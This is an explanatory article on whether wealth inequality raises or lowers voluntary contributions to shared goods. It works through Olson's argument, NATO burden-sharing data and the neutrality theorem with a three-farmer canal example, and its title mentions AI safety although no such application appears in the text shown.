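# Wealth inequality and voluntary contributions to public goods: the theory and its use for AI safety

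## What does it mean to say that inequality helps or harms a shared good?

Many shared goods depend on voluntary contributions. Farmers clean the canal they share, and fishers throw back young fish, often when no authority could make them do so. The total then depends on how much each member chooses to give, and that depends on how much they own and how much they stand to gain. Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a group of rich and poor members does better than a group of equals. Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in 1965 that unequal groups are the most likely to provide a shared good. The economists Pranab Bardhan and Jeff Dayton-Johnson surveyed studies of real irrigation systems in *Unequal Irrigators* and found mostly the opposite. A theorem from the 1980s implies that, within limits, the distribution of wealth doesn't affect the total. These results conflict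 less than they seem to, because "inequality" and "doing better" can each mean several things.

### Public goods and common-pool resources

A *public good* is something that all members of a group enjoy once it exists, regardless of who paid, and that one member's use does not reduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the first property with a streetlight: if Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home in its light. The second property comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 described goods whose use by one person leads to "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". National defence is the standard example of a good with both properties.

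A *common-pool resource* is a shared stock, such as a fishery, where each user's take leaves less for others and excluding users is hard, though not necessarily impossible. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom applied the term to natural or man-made systems large enough to make exclusion costly.

A village irrigation canal involves both kinds of good. The water is a common-pool resource, because the water one farmer uses is gone for the others. The upkeep of the canal is close to a public good, because a clear channel helps everyone along it, including farmers who didn't help clear it. Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007), in *Wealth inequality and collective action*, build their theory around this case, in which farmers combine their own land with shared water to grow rice, harming one another by using water and helping one another by maintaining the system.

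Taking less from a shared resource is a way of contributing to a public good, so overusing the resource amounts to contributing too little. A fisher who releases immature fish loses part of today's catch, and everyone who fishes there next season gains. Economists can therefore count the fish left in the water as a contribution, just as they would count a day spent cleaning a canal. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson call both restraint and maintenance "approximately public goods".

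The qualifier "approximately" matters because the spared fish eventually go to whoever catches them. *Economics of Common Property Management Regimes* (Baland and Platteau, 2001) uses different models for different ways of dividing the benefit. In the model of a pure public good, every member enjoys the whole amount. In another, each member receives a predetermined share, such as a farmer's fraction of the irrigated land. In a third, a user's share of the harvest depends on how hard that user harvests. Restraint is then a bigger sacrifice, because a fisher who holds back also gives everybody else a larger share of the catch. If effort costs nothing, users in this third model keep adding it even after extra effort starts to reduce the total catch.

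### A canal with three farmers

Suppose three farmers share a canal and own 40 units of wealth each, 120 in all. Farmer $i$ divides wealth $w_i$ between a *contribution* $g_i$ to the upkeep of the canal and private consumption $x_i$, so that $x_i + g_i = w_i$. One unit of wealth buys one unit of upkeep, and total upkeep $G$ is the sum of the three contributions. Let each farmer's payoff be $x_i \times G$, private consumption multiplied by upkeep. (Multiplying is only a convenient way to describe people who want some of both.)

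If two of the farmers give 10 each, the third farmer's payoff from giving $g$ is $(40-g)(20+g)$. That payoff is highest at $g = 10$, where it is 30 × 30 = 900; giving 9 or 11 yields 899. The same calculation applies to all three farmers, so contributions of 10 each form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Total upkeep in this equilibrium is 30.

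The farmers would all do better if each gave 20. Upkeep would be 60, each farmer's private consumption would be 20, and every payoff would rise to 1,200. But a farmer who expects the other two to give 20 each can keep all 40 of his units and still have 40 units of upkeep, for a payoff of 1,600. Relying on other people's contributions in this way is called *free riding*.

Free riding can be partial, as in this village, where the farmers still give something. It is total in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people. If they split the cost, each would gain 25, but anyone who paid alone would lose 50. Each does best if the other pays, so neither pays and the station never goes on air.

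Upkeep in this village is also a *normal good*, meaning that actors want more of it when they become richer. If a farmer had 50 units instead of 40 and the neighbours still gave 20, the farmer would give 15 instead of 10 and spend the other five extra units privately. Most of the theory assumes that the shared good is normal. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) note in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that without this assumption economists can still prove some of the main results, but not that the contribution game has only one equilibrium.

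### How much upkeep would be efficient?

One more unit of upkeep costs somebody one unit of private consumption, and all three farmers benefit from it at once. The cost should therefore be set against the sum of what the unit is worth to each of them. This is Samuelson's condition: provision is efficient when the summed marginal benefits equal the marginal cost. As a formula,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} MRS_i = MC,$$

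where $MRS_i$, the marginal rate of substitution, is the amount of private consumption that actor $i$ would give up for one more unit of the good, and $MC$ is the cost of that unit.

In the example, $MRS_i$ equals $x_i / G$ and the marginal cost is 1. At the Nash equilibrium, each farmer values another unit at 30/30 = 1, which only just matches the cost, so no one contributes more. The three valuations add up to 3, so the village forgoes a unit worth three times its cost. At $G = 60$, with 20 units of private consumption each, every farmer values another unit at one third, and the valuations add up to 1. With this payoff, the efficient total is 60 however wealth is distributed among the farmers, but in general it can change with the distribution.

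Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls the condition the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis when the taxes that pay for the good do not distort people's choices. It is a benchmark rather than a prediction. To apply it, a government would have to know what the good is worth to each person, as the textbook chapter *Public Goods* points out, and in practice would have to rely on what people choose to reveal.

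### Three ways to score the outcome

Now suppose one farmer owns 100 units and the other two own 10 each. The rich farmer's best choice is to give 50. The poor farmers give nothing, because giving a single unit would lower a poor farmer's payoff from 10 × 50 = 500 to 9 × 51 = 459.

| Wealth of the three farmers | Contributions | Total upkeep $G$ | Payoffs | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, each choosing alone | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 900, 900, 900 | 2,700 |
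| 100, 10, 10, each choosing alone | 50, 0, 0 | 50 | 2,500, 500, 500 | 3,500 |
| 40, 40, 40, at the efficient total | 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 1,200, 1,200, 1,200 | 3,600 |

Whether inequality helped this village depends on the measure. The amount provided rose from 30 to 50. The *joint surplus*, which is the total benefit to all actors minus their total cost, also rose. Here it equals the sum of the payoffs, which already account for each farmer's cost because whatever a farmer gives is missing from $x_i$. But two of the three farmers are much worse off, because 20 extra units of upkeep do not make up for the 30 units of wealth that each of them lost. The change is therefore far from a *Pareto improvement*, which is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

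Provision and joint surplus rise together here, but they don't always. In the model of Bardhan and colleagues, concentrating land in fewer hands can raise contributions to the shared good but make the use of land less efficient, because an extra field adds less to a large farm's output than to a small one's. Joint surplus could therefore rise or fall.

Field researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure, and the choice affects what they find. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report on a study of 48 irrigation units in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. More unequal landholding was associated with worse canal maintenance, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether farmers obeyed the water rules. Quarrels over water were most common at moderate levels of inequality.

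### Four things that can be unequal

So far the farmers have differed only in wealth, but they may also differ in their *share* of the benefit, written $s_i$ and also called their interest in the good. Baland and Platteau measure a farmer's share by the fraction of the irrigated area that the farmer owns, and a fisher's share by the fraction of the fleet. A farmer with half the land gets half the value of a clean canal, and so has more reason to clean it than a farmer with less land, even if both have the same amount of money.

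Wealth does not always remove limits on a person's capacity to contribute. A fisher can release young fish only from nets he operates himself, and a farmer can usually build barriers against erosion only on the fields he cultivates. Bardhan and colleagues stress that people in poor farming regions often contribute labour, and that labour and capital do not convert freely into each other.

Finally, people differ in their *exit options*, or what they can earn by leaving the shared resource and using their wealth elsewhere. Someone with a good exit option has less to lose if the resource fails. Exit options do not always improve with wealth. In a Ugandan forest that Baland and Platteau visited, the villagers faced two groups of outsiders with little stake in the forest: poor charcoal-makers who kept moving on, and rich businessmen from the capital who sent trucks to cut timber at night.

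A large landowner may have more of all four, but they can have opposite effects. A larger share gives the landowner more reason to maintain the canal, while a profitable business in town gives less. Farmers at the head of the canal take water first, and where land markets work well, this advantage raises the price of their land and so counts as wealth. But those markets often work badly, so the richer farmers aren't always at the head. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson mention a Nepali system whose richer farmers are at the tail, where water arrives last. It is better maintained than systems with poorer farmers at the tail.

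### Comparing distributions of a fixed total

The theorems about wealth compare different ways of dividing the same total. They do this using *unequalising transfers*, which shift wealth from a poorer to a richer actor and keep the total constant. Faias and colleagues define a redistribution as a change that loses no resources and leaves nobody with negative wealth. If the total changed too, the effect of inequality would be confused with the effect of greater wealth. For example, if one farmer's wealth rose from 40 to 100 and the neighbours kept their 40 each, upkeep would rise from 30 to 50, but the village would also have 60 more units to spend. Field studies seldom allow such a clean comparison. Baland and Platteau warn that the make-up of a group of users may itself result from the users' own decisions in light of local conditions.

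It also matters whether a model makes wealth or costs more unequal. Some models widen the spread of users' costs, on the grounds that richer people get cheaper credit. Baland and Platteau doubt that this is equivalent to transferring wealth. A poor farmer who already borrows from the moneylender may pay the same rate after becoming poorer still. A transfer of wealth from poor to rich would then lower costs for the rich without raising them for the poor, whereas a wider spread of costs around the same average would raise costs for the poor.

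Authors who seem to contradict one another have often varied or measured different things. Olson varied the members' interest in a public good and considered how likely the group was to get it. The neutrality theorem from the 1980s concerns shifts of wealth among people who all contribute, and its main result is about the amount provided. In Baland and Platteau's harvesting model, a transfer that increases inequality can leave a poor fisher able to pay for fewer boats. This lowers total fishing effort, which is an improvement if the ground is overfished. Sometimes the results differ because the goods do. In *Inequality, Market Imperfections, and Collective Action Problems*, Bardhan and Ghatak found that inequality reduces efficiency for public goods, whereas for common-pool resources efficiency first rises with inequality and then falls. When the same two economists, working with Karaivanov,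 separated contributors to public goods from non-contributors, they found that equality within each group raises joint surplus, but some inequality between the groups can raise it further.

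## Why did Olson expect unequal groups to provide more?

*The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson's 1965 book, is mainly about group size. It tries to explain why large groups so often fail to get things that all their members want, and Olson's remark about inequality is close to a by-product. A member bears the full cost of his contribution but receives only a fraction of the benefit, and in a large group of equals that fraction is tiny. Some member's fraction can be large if the group is either small or unequal.

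Olson illustrated this with property owners who lobby for a tax cut. The owner of vast estates saves far more from the cut than a man with a cottage. He may save so much that he would pay for the whole campaign himself. The cottager then gets the lower tax rate without spending anything.

A group is *privileged*, in Olson's term, if at least one member would gain from providing the good even while paying for all of it. Such a group needs no organisation or agreement, and Olson presumed that it would get the good. He allowed that each member might hold back in the mistaken belief that another will pay, but he doubted that people would make this mistake forever. Groups without such a member need an agreement. If they are small enough for members to notice who pays, Olson thought they might or might not get the good. If they are very large, he expected them not to get it without compulsion or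 some private reward for contributors.

### The largest share pays for everything

The argument is easy to write down as a model. Let $V(G)$ be the total benefit that the group gets from an amount $G$ of the good, measured in the same units as the cost. Actor $i$ receives the share $s_i$ of that benefit and pays for its own contribution $g_i$, so its payoff is

$$s_i V(G) - g_i.$$

Baland and Platteau recommend this kind of payoff when users can sell what the resource yields, because benefits and costs are then both in money. The payoff used earlier for the canal, $x_i \times G$, instead suits farmers who eat their own rice.

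One more unit costs its contributor 1 and brings actor $i$ a gain of $s_i V'(G)$, where $V'(G)$ is the extra benefit to the whole group. Actor $i$ therefore keeps contributing until

$$s_i V'(G) = 1.$$

Everyone faces the same $G$, so this condition cannot hold for two actors with different shares at once. When the largest shareholder stops, a further unit is worth 1 to him and less than 1 to everyone else, so the others have no reason to give anything.

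Suppose the three farmers now sell their rice, and $V(G) = 20\sqrt{G}$. Then $V'(G) = 10/\sqrt{G}$, and the farmer with the largest share $s$ of the irrigated land pays for $100s^2$ units of upkeep. The efficient amount is 100, where one more unit is worth 1 to the whole village.

| Shares of the land | Upkeep $G$ | Total benefit | Net gain of the payer | Net gain of each neighbour | Joint surplus |
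|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, one farmer pays | 11 | 67 | 11 | 22 | 56 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 9/10, 1/20, 1/20 | 81 | 180 | 81 | 9 | 99 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, efficient amount, equal payments | 100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 100 |

(With equal shares all three farmers are tied for the largest, and the model fixes only the total of 11. Any split of the cost is an equilibrium.)

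The kind of inequality Olson had in mind raises upkeep a lot in this example. Upkeep more than doubles if one farmer owns half the land instead of three farmers owning a third each, and it comes fairly close to the efficient amount if one farmer owns nine tenths. Inequality can also make up for the size of a group. If ten equal farmers shared the same total benefit, upkeep would be 1, whereas in a village of a hundred where one farmer owned half the land, it would still be 25.

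But provision falls short unless one farmer owns everything. Even the owner of nine tenths ignores the tenth of the benefit that goes to his neighbours. Olson insisted that unequal groups still provide less than their members would like, even though they provide more than equal groups.

Olson also noticed that the largest member bears a disproportionate share of the cost. In the second row, the big landowner receives half the benefit but pays the entire cost. His net gain is 25, the same as that of each neighbour, who owns half as much land. If one neighbour owned 30 percent and the other 20, the first would gain 30, more than the big landowner. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word. The large member can't easily escape it by threatening to stop paying, since he would lose more than anyone if he carried out the threat.

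### When the first unit is expensive

With this benefit function every group is privileged, because the first small amount of upkeep is worth much more than it costs. Olson thought real cases were usually different. The first unit of a shared good tends to cost more than later ones, either because the good can't be provided in small amounts or because somebody has to set up an organisation first. Whether the group gets any of the good is then a separate question from how much it gets, and Olson cared more about the first question.

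Suppose the farmers have to hire a dredger for 20 before any cleaning can start. A farmer who owns a share $s$ of the land and acts alone now nets $100s^2 - 20$. With a third of the land he would lose about 9, so he does nothing. With half the land he would gain 5, so he hires the dredger and buys the same 25 units of upkeep as before. The break-even share is about 45 percent.

Three equal farmers could still clean the canal together and, at the efficient amount, share a surplus of 80, but they can't count on any one of them to do it unprompted. Baland and Platteau find the same pattern in a model of a drain or a well that is useless until it is finished. When no member would build it alone, one equilibrium is that nobody pays, even though everybody could be better off. That equilibrium disappears once one member's share is worth more than the whole cost. This is probably the best case for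 Olson's view, since inequality here can determine whether the good is provided at all.

### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser tested the argument with data in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They treat a military alliance as a small group, its common defence as a public good, and each country as an actor that pursues its own interest. They imagine two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that would each arm themselves if they had no ally. When they form an alliance, Big buys as much defence as it would have bought alone. That is already more than Little would have chosen, so Little buys nothing.

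This simple version, like the linear share model, leaves out *income effects*. It assumes that what an actor has already given up doesn't change how much more it is willing to give. Olson conceded in a footnote to his book that this was too simple. A large member who has given a great deal has less left for everything else and grows more reluctant, while a small member who gets the good free is in effect richer and may want to spend some of the gain on more of it. The canal payoff $x_i \times G$ does include income effects. Under it, farmers who own 45, 40 and 35 units of wealth give 15, 10 and 5. They all contribute, but the richest gives a third of his wealth and the poorest only a seventh.

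Olson and Zeckhauser reach a similar conclusion for alliances. In their example, Big is a country exactly twice the size of Little, with the same income per head and the same tastes, and it pays exactly twice as much for defence. Both countries enjoy the same defence, and another unit would cost either of them the same, but it would be worth twice as much to Big. Either Big wants to buy more or Little wants to buy less, so proportional burdens can't last. They allow one exception: in all-out war or extreme danger, a country may put everything it can into defence no matter what its allies provide. Britain, for example, did not cut its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew.

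To test this, they ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product in 1964 and by the share of it that each spent on defence. The United States ranked first on both measures, spending 9.0 percent on defence, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7 percent. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. This is statistically significant at the 5 percent level on a one-sided test. The correlation for 1960 was 0.64.

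With only fourteen countries, though, a single country can change the result considerably. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence percentage, but Olson and Zeckhauser point out that it was using forces against the independence movement in Angola, which had little to do with NATO. Leaving out Portugal raises the 1964 correlation to about 0.73, while leaving out only the United States lowers it to about 0.36, which is too low to be statistically significant with so few countries.

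NATO's members paid for shared depots and pipelines under a different rule, with each country covering a fixed percentage of every addition. For these costs the correlation was −0.54, meaning that smaller economies tended to devote a larger share of their income to them. The linear share model shows why the rule matters. If each farmer pays the fraction $s_i$ of every unit, he compares a gain of $s_i V'(G)$ with a cost of $s_i$, so all three farmers want the efficient 100 units. Olson and Zeckhauser took the contrast as evidence that incentives, not national character, explain the pattern. They also acknowledged that the depots and pipelines were in continental Europe, where the smaller members could earn money from building them, so the payment rule may not fully explain the difference.

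All of this evidence is about how one alliance divided its burden. It doesn't test Olson's claim about inequality, which depends on whether NATO had more defence than fourteen equal countries would have bought. Olson and Zeckhauser even suggested that NATO's smaller members form a union, so that they would face the United States as more nearly equal partners and have reason to contribute more.

### Does more inequality always help?

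In the linear share model, provision depends only on the largest share. If the farmers in one village own 50, 25 and 25 percent of the land, and those in another own 45, 45 and 10 percent, the second village has the higher Gini coefficient (0.23 against 0.17), a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. But its upkeep is 20, compared with 25 in the first, because its largest share is smaller.

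A transfer that makes shares more unequal cannot shrink the largest share, so in this model it never reduces upkeep. It may well leave upkeep unchanged, however. If one of the quarter-owners sells land to the other until they hold 10 and 40 percent, upkeep stays at 25.

Even this modest version of the claim holds only if the small members' contributions are dispensable. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996), in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, distinguish the claim that the larger member has more interest in the shared good from the claim that making the members more unequal will produce more of it. They find that the first is often true where the second is false. Transferring wealth from a small member to a large one strengthens the large member's reason to contribute but weakens the small member's. In the linear share model, the weaker incentive doesn't reduce the total contribution,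 because the small member was already giving nothing. In their fishery, the small fisher may have been limiting his catch, and he may stop doing so after losing wealth.

A related objection is that Olson's argument treats a unit of effort as equally useful whoever supplies it. This is reasonable for money but much less so for weeding, where one neglected field can reseed the others. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, vary how easily one member's effort can replace another's and look for the division of benefits that yields the highest joint surplus. They find that equal shares are best in a wide range of cases, and that giving everything to one member is best only when efforts are very close substitutes.

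The model also assumes a single round, whereas neighbours who share a canal deal with each other for decades and can punish a free rider the next year. Dagnelie (2008) finds in *Inequality and a Repeated Joint Project* that unequal shares make such cooperation harder to sustain, in that members have to be more patient. A member with a small share has little to lose if cooperation breaks down. So Olson's argument looks strongest for a group whose members act separately, and it's a poor guide to one that already cooperates.

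### A large share is not the same as a large fortune

By members of unequal "size", Olson meant members with unequal shares of the benefit, not unequal wealth, as Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2002) note in *Inequality, Market Imperfections, and the Voluntary Provision of Collective Goods*. But wealthier members often do have larger shares. Zeckhauser (2015) drew this link for alliances in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, explaining that a country twice as big benefits twice as much from common defence if the threat and the income per head are the same.

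Those conditions don't always hold. If two allies have equal incomes, the one on the enemy's border will probably care more about defence and spend more on it.

In the linear share model, the distribution of money hardly affects upkeep. If the farmers own 50, 25 and 25 percent of the land, they can redistribute money among themselves and upkeep will stay at 25, as long as the largest landowner can afford it. If he has only 10 units to spend, upkeep falls to 10, because his neighbours, with a quarter of the land each, wouldn't pay for any upkeep beyond about 6. Giving him more money would then raise upkeep, and if he has the least cash of the three, it would also divide the cash more equally.

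## Why can redistribution among contributors leave the total unchanged?

In the linear share model only the largest landowner pays, so moving wealth among the farmers changes nothing unless he runs short of money. With the canal payoff $x_i \times G$, several farmers can pay at once, so a transfer may make one contributor richer and another poorer. The total can stay the same even then. This is surprising because people differ in how much of an extra unit of wealth they give, so moving wealth from a reluctant contributor to a keen one would seem to raise the total.

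Until the early 1980s, economists generally assumed that redistributing wealth among contributors could change the total they gave. This seemed useful for countries with weak tax systems, because a government that couldn't pay for a shared good itself might still get more of it by changing who had the money.

Warr (1983) showed in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* that moving income among contributors does not change the total they give, provided that everyone affected contributes and nobody loses more than they were giving. This holds however much their tastes differ. Economists call the result *neutrality*. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved a more general version in *On the private provision of public goods*, using what has become the standard model of voluntary contributions.

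### Choosing the total instead of the gift

In the 1986 model, actor $i$ chooses private consumption $x_i$ and a contribution $g_i$ to maximise

$$U_i(x_i, G) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + g_i = w_i, \quad g_i \ge 0.$$

As in the canal village, $G$ is the sum of all contributions and a unit costs everyone the same. All actors choose their contributions at the same time, each taking the others' as given. They care how much of the good exists but not who paid for it. Their tastes may differ, so $U$ has a subscript. Every actor enjoys the whole of $G$, so there are no shares $s_i$ here.

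The model becomes much easier to understand after a little rearranging. Let $G_{-i}$ be what everyone except $i$ gives. Adding it to both sides of the budget yields

$$x_i + G = w_i + G_{-i}, \quad G \ge G_{-i}.$$

In effect, actor $i$ chooses the total $G$ from a budget of his own wealth plus everyone else's contributions. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, call this budget *full income*. The one restriction is that he can't choose a total below what the others provide, because he can't turn his neighbours' work on the canal back into rice for himself.

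With the payoff $x_i \times G$, a farmer does best by splitting his full income evenly between private consumption and upkeep. Suppose a farmer owns 40 units and his neighbours give 20. His full income is 60, so he wants 30 units of upkeep and adds 10 to what his neighbours provide. If he owned 50 and his neighbours gave 10, his full income would still be 60, so he would add 20. Either way he ends up with 30 units of upkeep and 30 of private consumption. For someone who contributes, a unit of his neighbours' contributions is therefore worth the same as a unit of his own wealth, and most of the theorem follows from this.

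### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that contributions are in a Nash equilibrium, and that wealth then moves among the contributors, with no one losing more than they were giving. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) states the theorem that there is a new Nash equilibrium in which each contributor changes their contribution by exactly the change in their wealth. Total contributions and everyone's private consumption stay the same.

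To prove this, one has to check that nobody would want to depart from the new contributions. Call the change in actor $i$'s wealth $\Delta_i$. The changes add up to zero, so if all the others adjust their contributions one for one, their combined contribution changes by $-\Delta_i$. Actor $i$'s full income is then

$$(w_i + \Delta_i) + (G_{-i} - \Delta_i) = w_i + G_{-i},$$

which is what it was before. The only thing that has changed for him is the smallest total he can choose.

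For an actor who lost wealth, this minimum is higher, because the others now give more. He can no longer choose some of the lowest totals, but he can still choose his original one, since he lost no more than he was giving. He has no new options, so he makes the same choice as before.

For an actor who gained wealth, the minimum is lower, so he has new options with less of the good and more private consumption than he could have had before. None of them is better for him than his original choice if his preferences are *convex*, which roughly means that he prefers balanced combinations to lopsided ones. His payoff then rises to a single peak and falls on both sides as he moves along his budget. He was giving something before the transfer, so he could already have moved a little towards less of the good, and he chose not to. Moving further would be worse still.

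So everyone chooses the same total and the same private consumption as before, which requires each actor to change his contribution by exactly $\Delta_i$. The argument doesn't work for an actor who was giving nothing. He may already have wanted more private consumption and less of the good, in which case he would keep at least part of a windfall.

In the village, start from 40 units each and move 5 units from the third farmer to the first:

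| Farmer's wealth | Neighbours' contributions | Full income | Upkeep wanted | Own contribution | Private consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 35 | 25 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 30 |

The first farmer puts all 5 of his extra units into the canal and the third farmer gives 5 fewer, so total upkeep is still 30.

Economists have applied the model to many settings besides villages, including households, as Faias and colleagues note. Suppose two parents decide separately how much of their own income to spend on their children. According to the theorem, a sum of money has the same effect whichever parent receives it, as long as both keep contributing.

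The same arithmetic applies to taxes. Suppose a government takes 5 units from each farmer in the original village and spends the 15 on upkeep. Each farmer then does best to cut his own contribution from 10 to 5, and the total is still 30. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this complete "crowding out" of private contributions among the 1986 paper's surprises. Faias and colleagues see the same logic in Ricardian equivalence, the claim that households offset government borrowing by saving more, because they expect to pay higher taxes later.

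### Only the contributors' total wealth matters

Warr proved the result in a different way, which shows more directly why individual fortunes drop out. A contributor keeps giving until another unit of the good is worth exactly one unit of private consumption to him. For any given total $G$, that condition fixes how much he consumes privately. Call this amount $\psi_i(G)$. Now add up the budgets of all $k$ contributors, and let $W$ be their total wealth:

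$$W - G = \psi_1(G) + \psi_2(G) + \dots + \psi_k(G).$$

This equation determines $G$ and contains no individual $w_i$. Warr allowed for many private goods. A transfer doesn't change anyone's consumption of any of them, so their prices don't change either.

With the payoff $x_i \times G$, another unit of upkeep is worth $x_i / G$ to a farmer, so he stops giving when his private consumption equals $G$. Every $\psi_i(G)$ is then simply $G$, and the equation becomes

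$$W - G = kG, \quad \text{so} \quad G = \frac{W}{k+1}.$$

Three contributors who own 120 units between them therefore contribute 30 in total. The formula also fits the village whose farmers own 100, 10 and 10. Only the richest farmer contributes, so $k = 1$, $W = 100$ and $G = 50$.

A farmer contributes only if he owns more than $G$, because he consumes that much himself. If the three farmers own 120 in total, each must own more than 30, three quarters of the average, for all of them to contribute. A transfer that leaves somebody with less than 30 changes both who contributes and the total contributed.

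If one of three contributing farmers gains 4 units of wealth, he gives 3 of them to the canal, each neighbour cuts his contribution by 1, and all three consume 1 unit more. Upkeep rises from 30 to 31 whichever farmer gains the wealth. Faias and colleagues point out that contributors are therefore indifferent about which of them receives any extra income.

Cornes and Hartley describe the contributors as behaving, in a well-defined sense, like a single individual, because their total contribution depends only on their combined wealth. But someone who owned all 120 units would buy the efficient 60 units of upkeep, while the contributors together buy only 30.

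The gap between actual and efficient upkeep widens as the group grows. One more unit of wealth raises upkeep by a quarter of a unit when there are three contributors, but by only an eleventh when there are ten. If each new farmer brings 40 units of wealth, upkeep rises from 30 towards 40 but never reaches it, while the efficient amount rises by 20 with each farmer. So Olson's pessimism about large groups holds in this model. Wealth inequality doesn't narrow the gap, at least while it is mild enough for everyone to keep contributing.

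### Farmers with different tastes

The farmers don't have to be alike for neutrality to hold. Suppose one of them cares more about the canal than the others do and has the payoff $x_i \times G^3$. He stops giving only when his private consumption is down to a third of $G$. The equation for the total is then

$$120 - G = \frac{G}{3} + G + G,$$

and upkeep is 36. If each farmer owns 40 units, the keen farmer gives 28 and his neighbours give 4 each.

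If 3 units of wealth moved from one neighbour to the keen farmer, and each of them assumed that everyone else's contribution stayed the same, the keen farmer would put three quarters of his gain, or 2.25, into the canal. The neighbour would cut his contribution by half of his loss, or 1.5, so upkeep would rise by 0.75. The old expectation that redistribution must change the total rests on this calculation.

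But this calculation leaves out the farmers' responses to each other. When the neighbour gives less, the keen farmer wants to give more than he had planned, which makes the neighbour want to cut back further. The only contributions that leave nobody wanting to change are 31, 1 and 4, which again add up to 36. The keen farmer gives 3 more and the neighbour 3 less, even though they would respond differently to a change in wealth if everyone else's contributions stayed fixed.

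### Could a transfer tip the village into another equilibrium?

The proof by full income shows that the adjusted contributions form an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. If the village had several equilibria, a transfer might move it from one to another, and the total could change. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian ruled this out by proving that the model has exactly one equilibrium when both the shared good and private consumption are normal.

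An equilibrium exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a general result about continuous functions. To show that there is only one, suppose there were two and the second had a smaller total. Because both goods are normal, contributors who are content with less of the shared good are also content with less private consumption. Everyone who contributed in the first equilibrium would therefore consume less in the second and so give more. But if all of them gave more, the total could not be smaller.

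Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser independently suggested that the theorem was correct but its original proof was not. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) responded with a clearer proof in *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, though they preferred to regard the old one as "unduly opaque rather than wrong". Cornes and Hartley (2007) have no doubt that the uniqueness argument is formally correct, but they note in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that not all readers have found it intuitive.

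Their own method establishes existence and uniqueness together. For each possible total, they work out how much each actor would give if that were the equilibrium total. In the canal village, a farmer would give $w_i - G$, or nothing if he owns less than $G$. With 40 units each and a total of 25, the three farmers would give 15 each, and their sum of 45 is too high. At a total of 35, they would give 5 each, and their sum of 15 is too low. Because the sum of the contributions falls as the total rises, the two can be equal only once, in this case at 30.

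The same example shows neutrality. Farmers who own 45, 40 and 35 would give 20, 15 and 10 at a total of 25, which adds up to 45. At a total of 35 they would give 10, 5 and 0, which adds up to 15. These are the same sums as before.

If the shared good were *inferior*, meaning that people want less of it as they get richer, there could be several equilibria, and Ley draws a case with three. The old outcome would still be an equilibrium after a transfer, but nothing in the model would guarantee that the actors stayed there.

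### Why contributors with the same tastes end up equally well off

If all contributors have the same preferences, $\psi_i(G)$ is the same for each of them. They also enjoy the same $G$, so their payoffs are equal however much each owns. The farmers who own 45, 40 and 35 units all get a payoff of 30 × 30 = 900, just as they did when each owned 40.

This remains true even when some farmers are close to giving nothing. If the farmers own 58, 31 and 31 units, they give 28, 1 and 1, and each still consumes 30. The richest farmer owns nearly twice as much as either neighbour and is no better off, because the disproportionate burden that Olson noticed here cancels the entire advantage of the extra wealth. A government that equalised the three farmers' wealth would therefore not change anyone's welfare.

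Contributors must have the same tastes to end up with equal payoffs, but not for neutrality to hold. In the village with the keen farmer, all three farmers own 40 units, but he consumes 12 units privately and his neighbours consume 36 each. After any transfer that leaves all three contributing, he still consumes 24 units less than each neighbour, even if the transfer makes him the richest of the three.

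## Who still contributes when wealth is very unequal?

When wealth moves from a poorer contributor to a richer one, the poorer one can make up for the loss by giving less, until he gives nothing. Any further loss comes out of his private consumption, so he can no longer offset the extra that the richer one contributes. Neutrality then fails because redistribution changes the total contributed, which depends on who is still giving.

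### The contribution threshold

If everyone has the same preferences, all contributors keep the same amount $\psi(G)$ for private consumption and give away the rest. Faias and colleagues use this fact to derive a *contribution threshold*, the wealth level $w^*$ at or below which an actor gives nothing:

$$w^* = \psi(G), \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} w_i - w^* & \text{if } w_i > w^* \\ 0 & \text{if } w_i \le w^*. \end{cases}$$

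An actor below the threshold is at a *corner solution*, an equilibrium choice at a limit, which here is a contribution of exactly zero.

With the payoff $x_i \times G$, the threshold equals upkeep, so it rises whenever upkeep does. A farmer with 32 units gives 2 of them if upkeep is 30 and none if it is 35.

We can find the equilibrium by assuming that all the farmers contribute, then dropping the poorest one at a time until no contribution is negative. Suppose the three farmers own 60, 40 and 20 units. If they all contributed, upkeep would be 120/4 = 30, and the poorest farmer's contribution would be −10. Without him, the other two own 100 units and provide 100/3, or 33.3. Both own more than that, so both contributions are positive and this is the equilibrium.

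| Wealth of the three farmers | Contributions | Upkeep $G$ (= $w^*$) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 900, 900, 900 |
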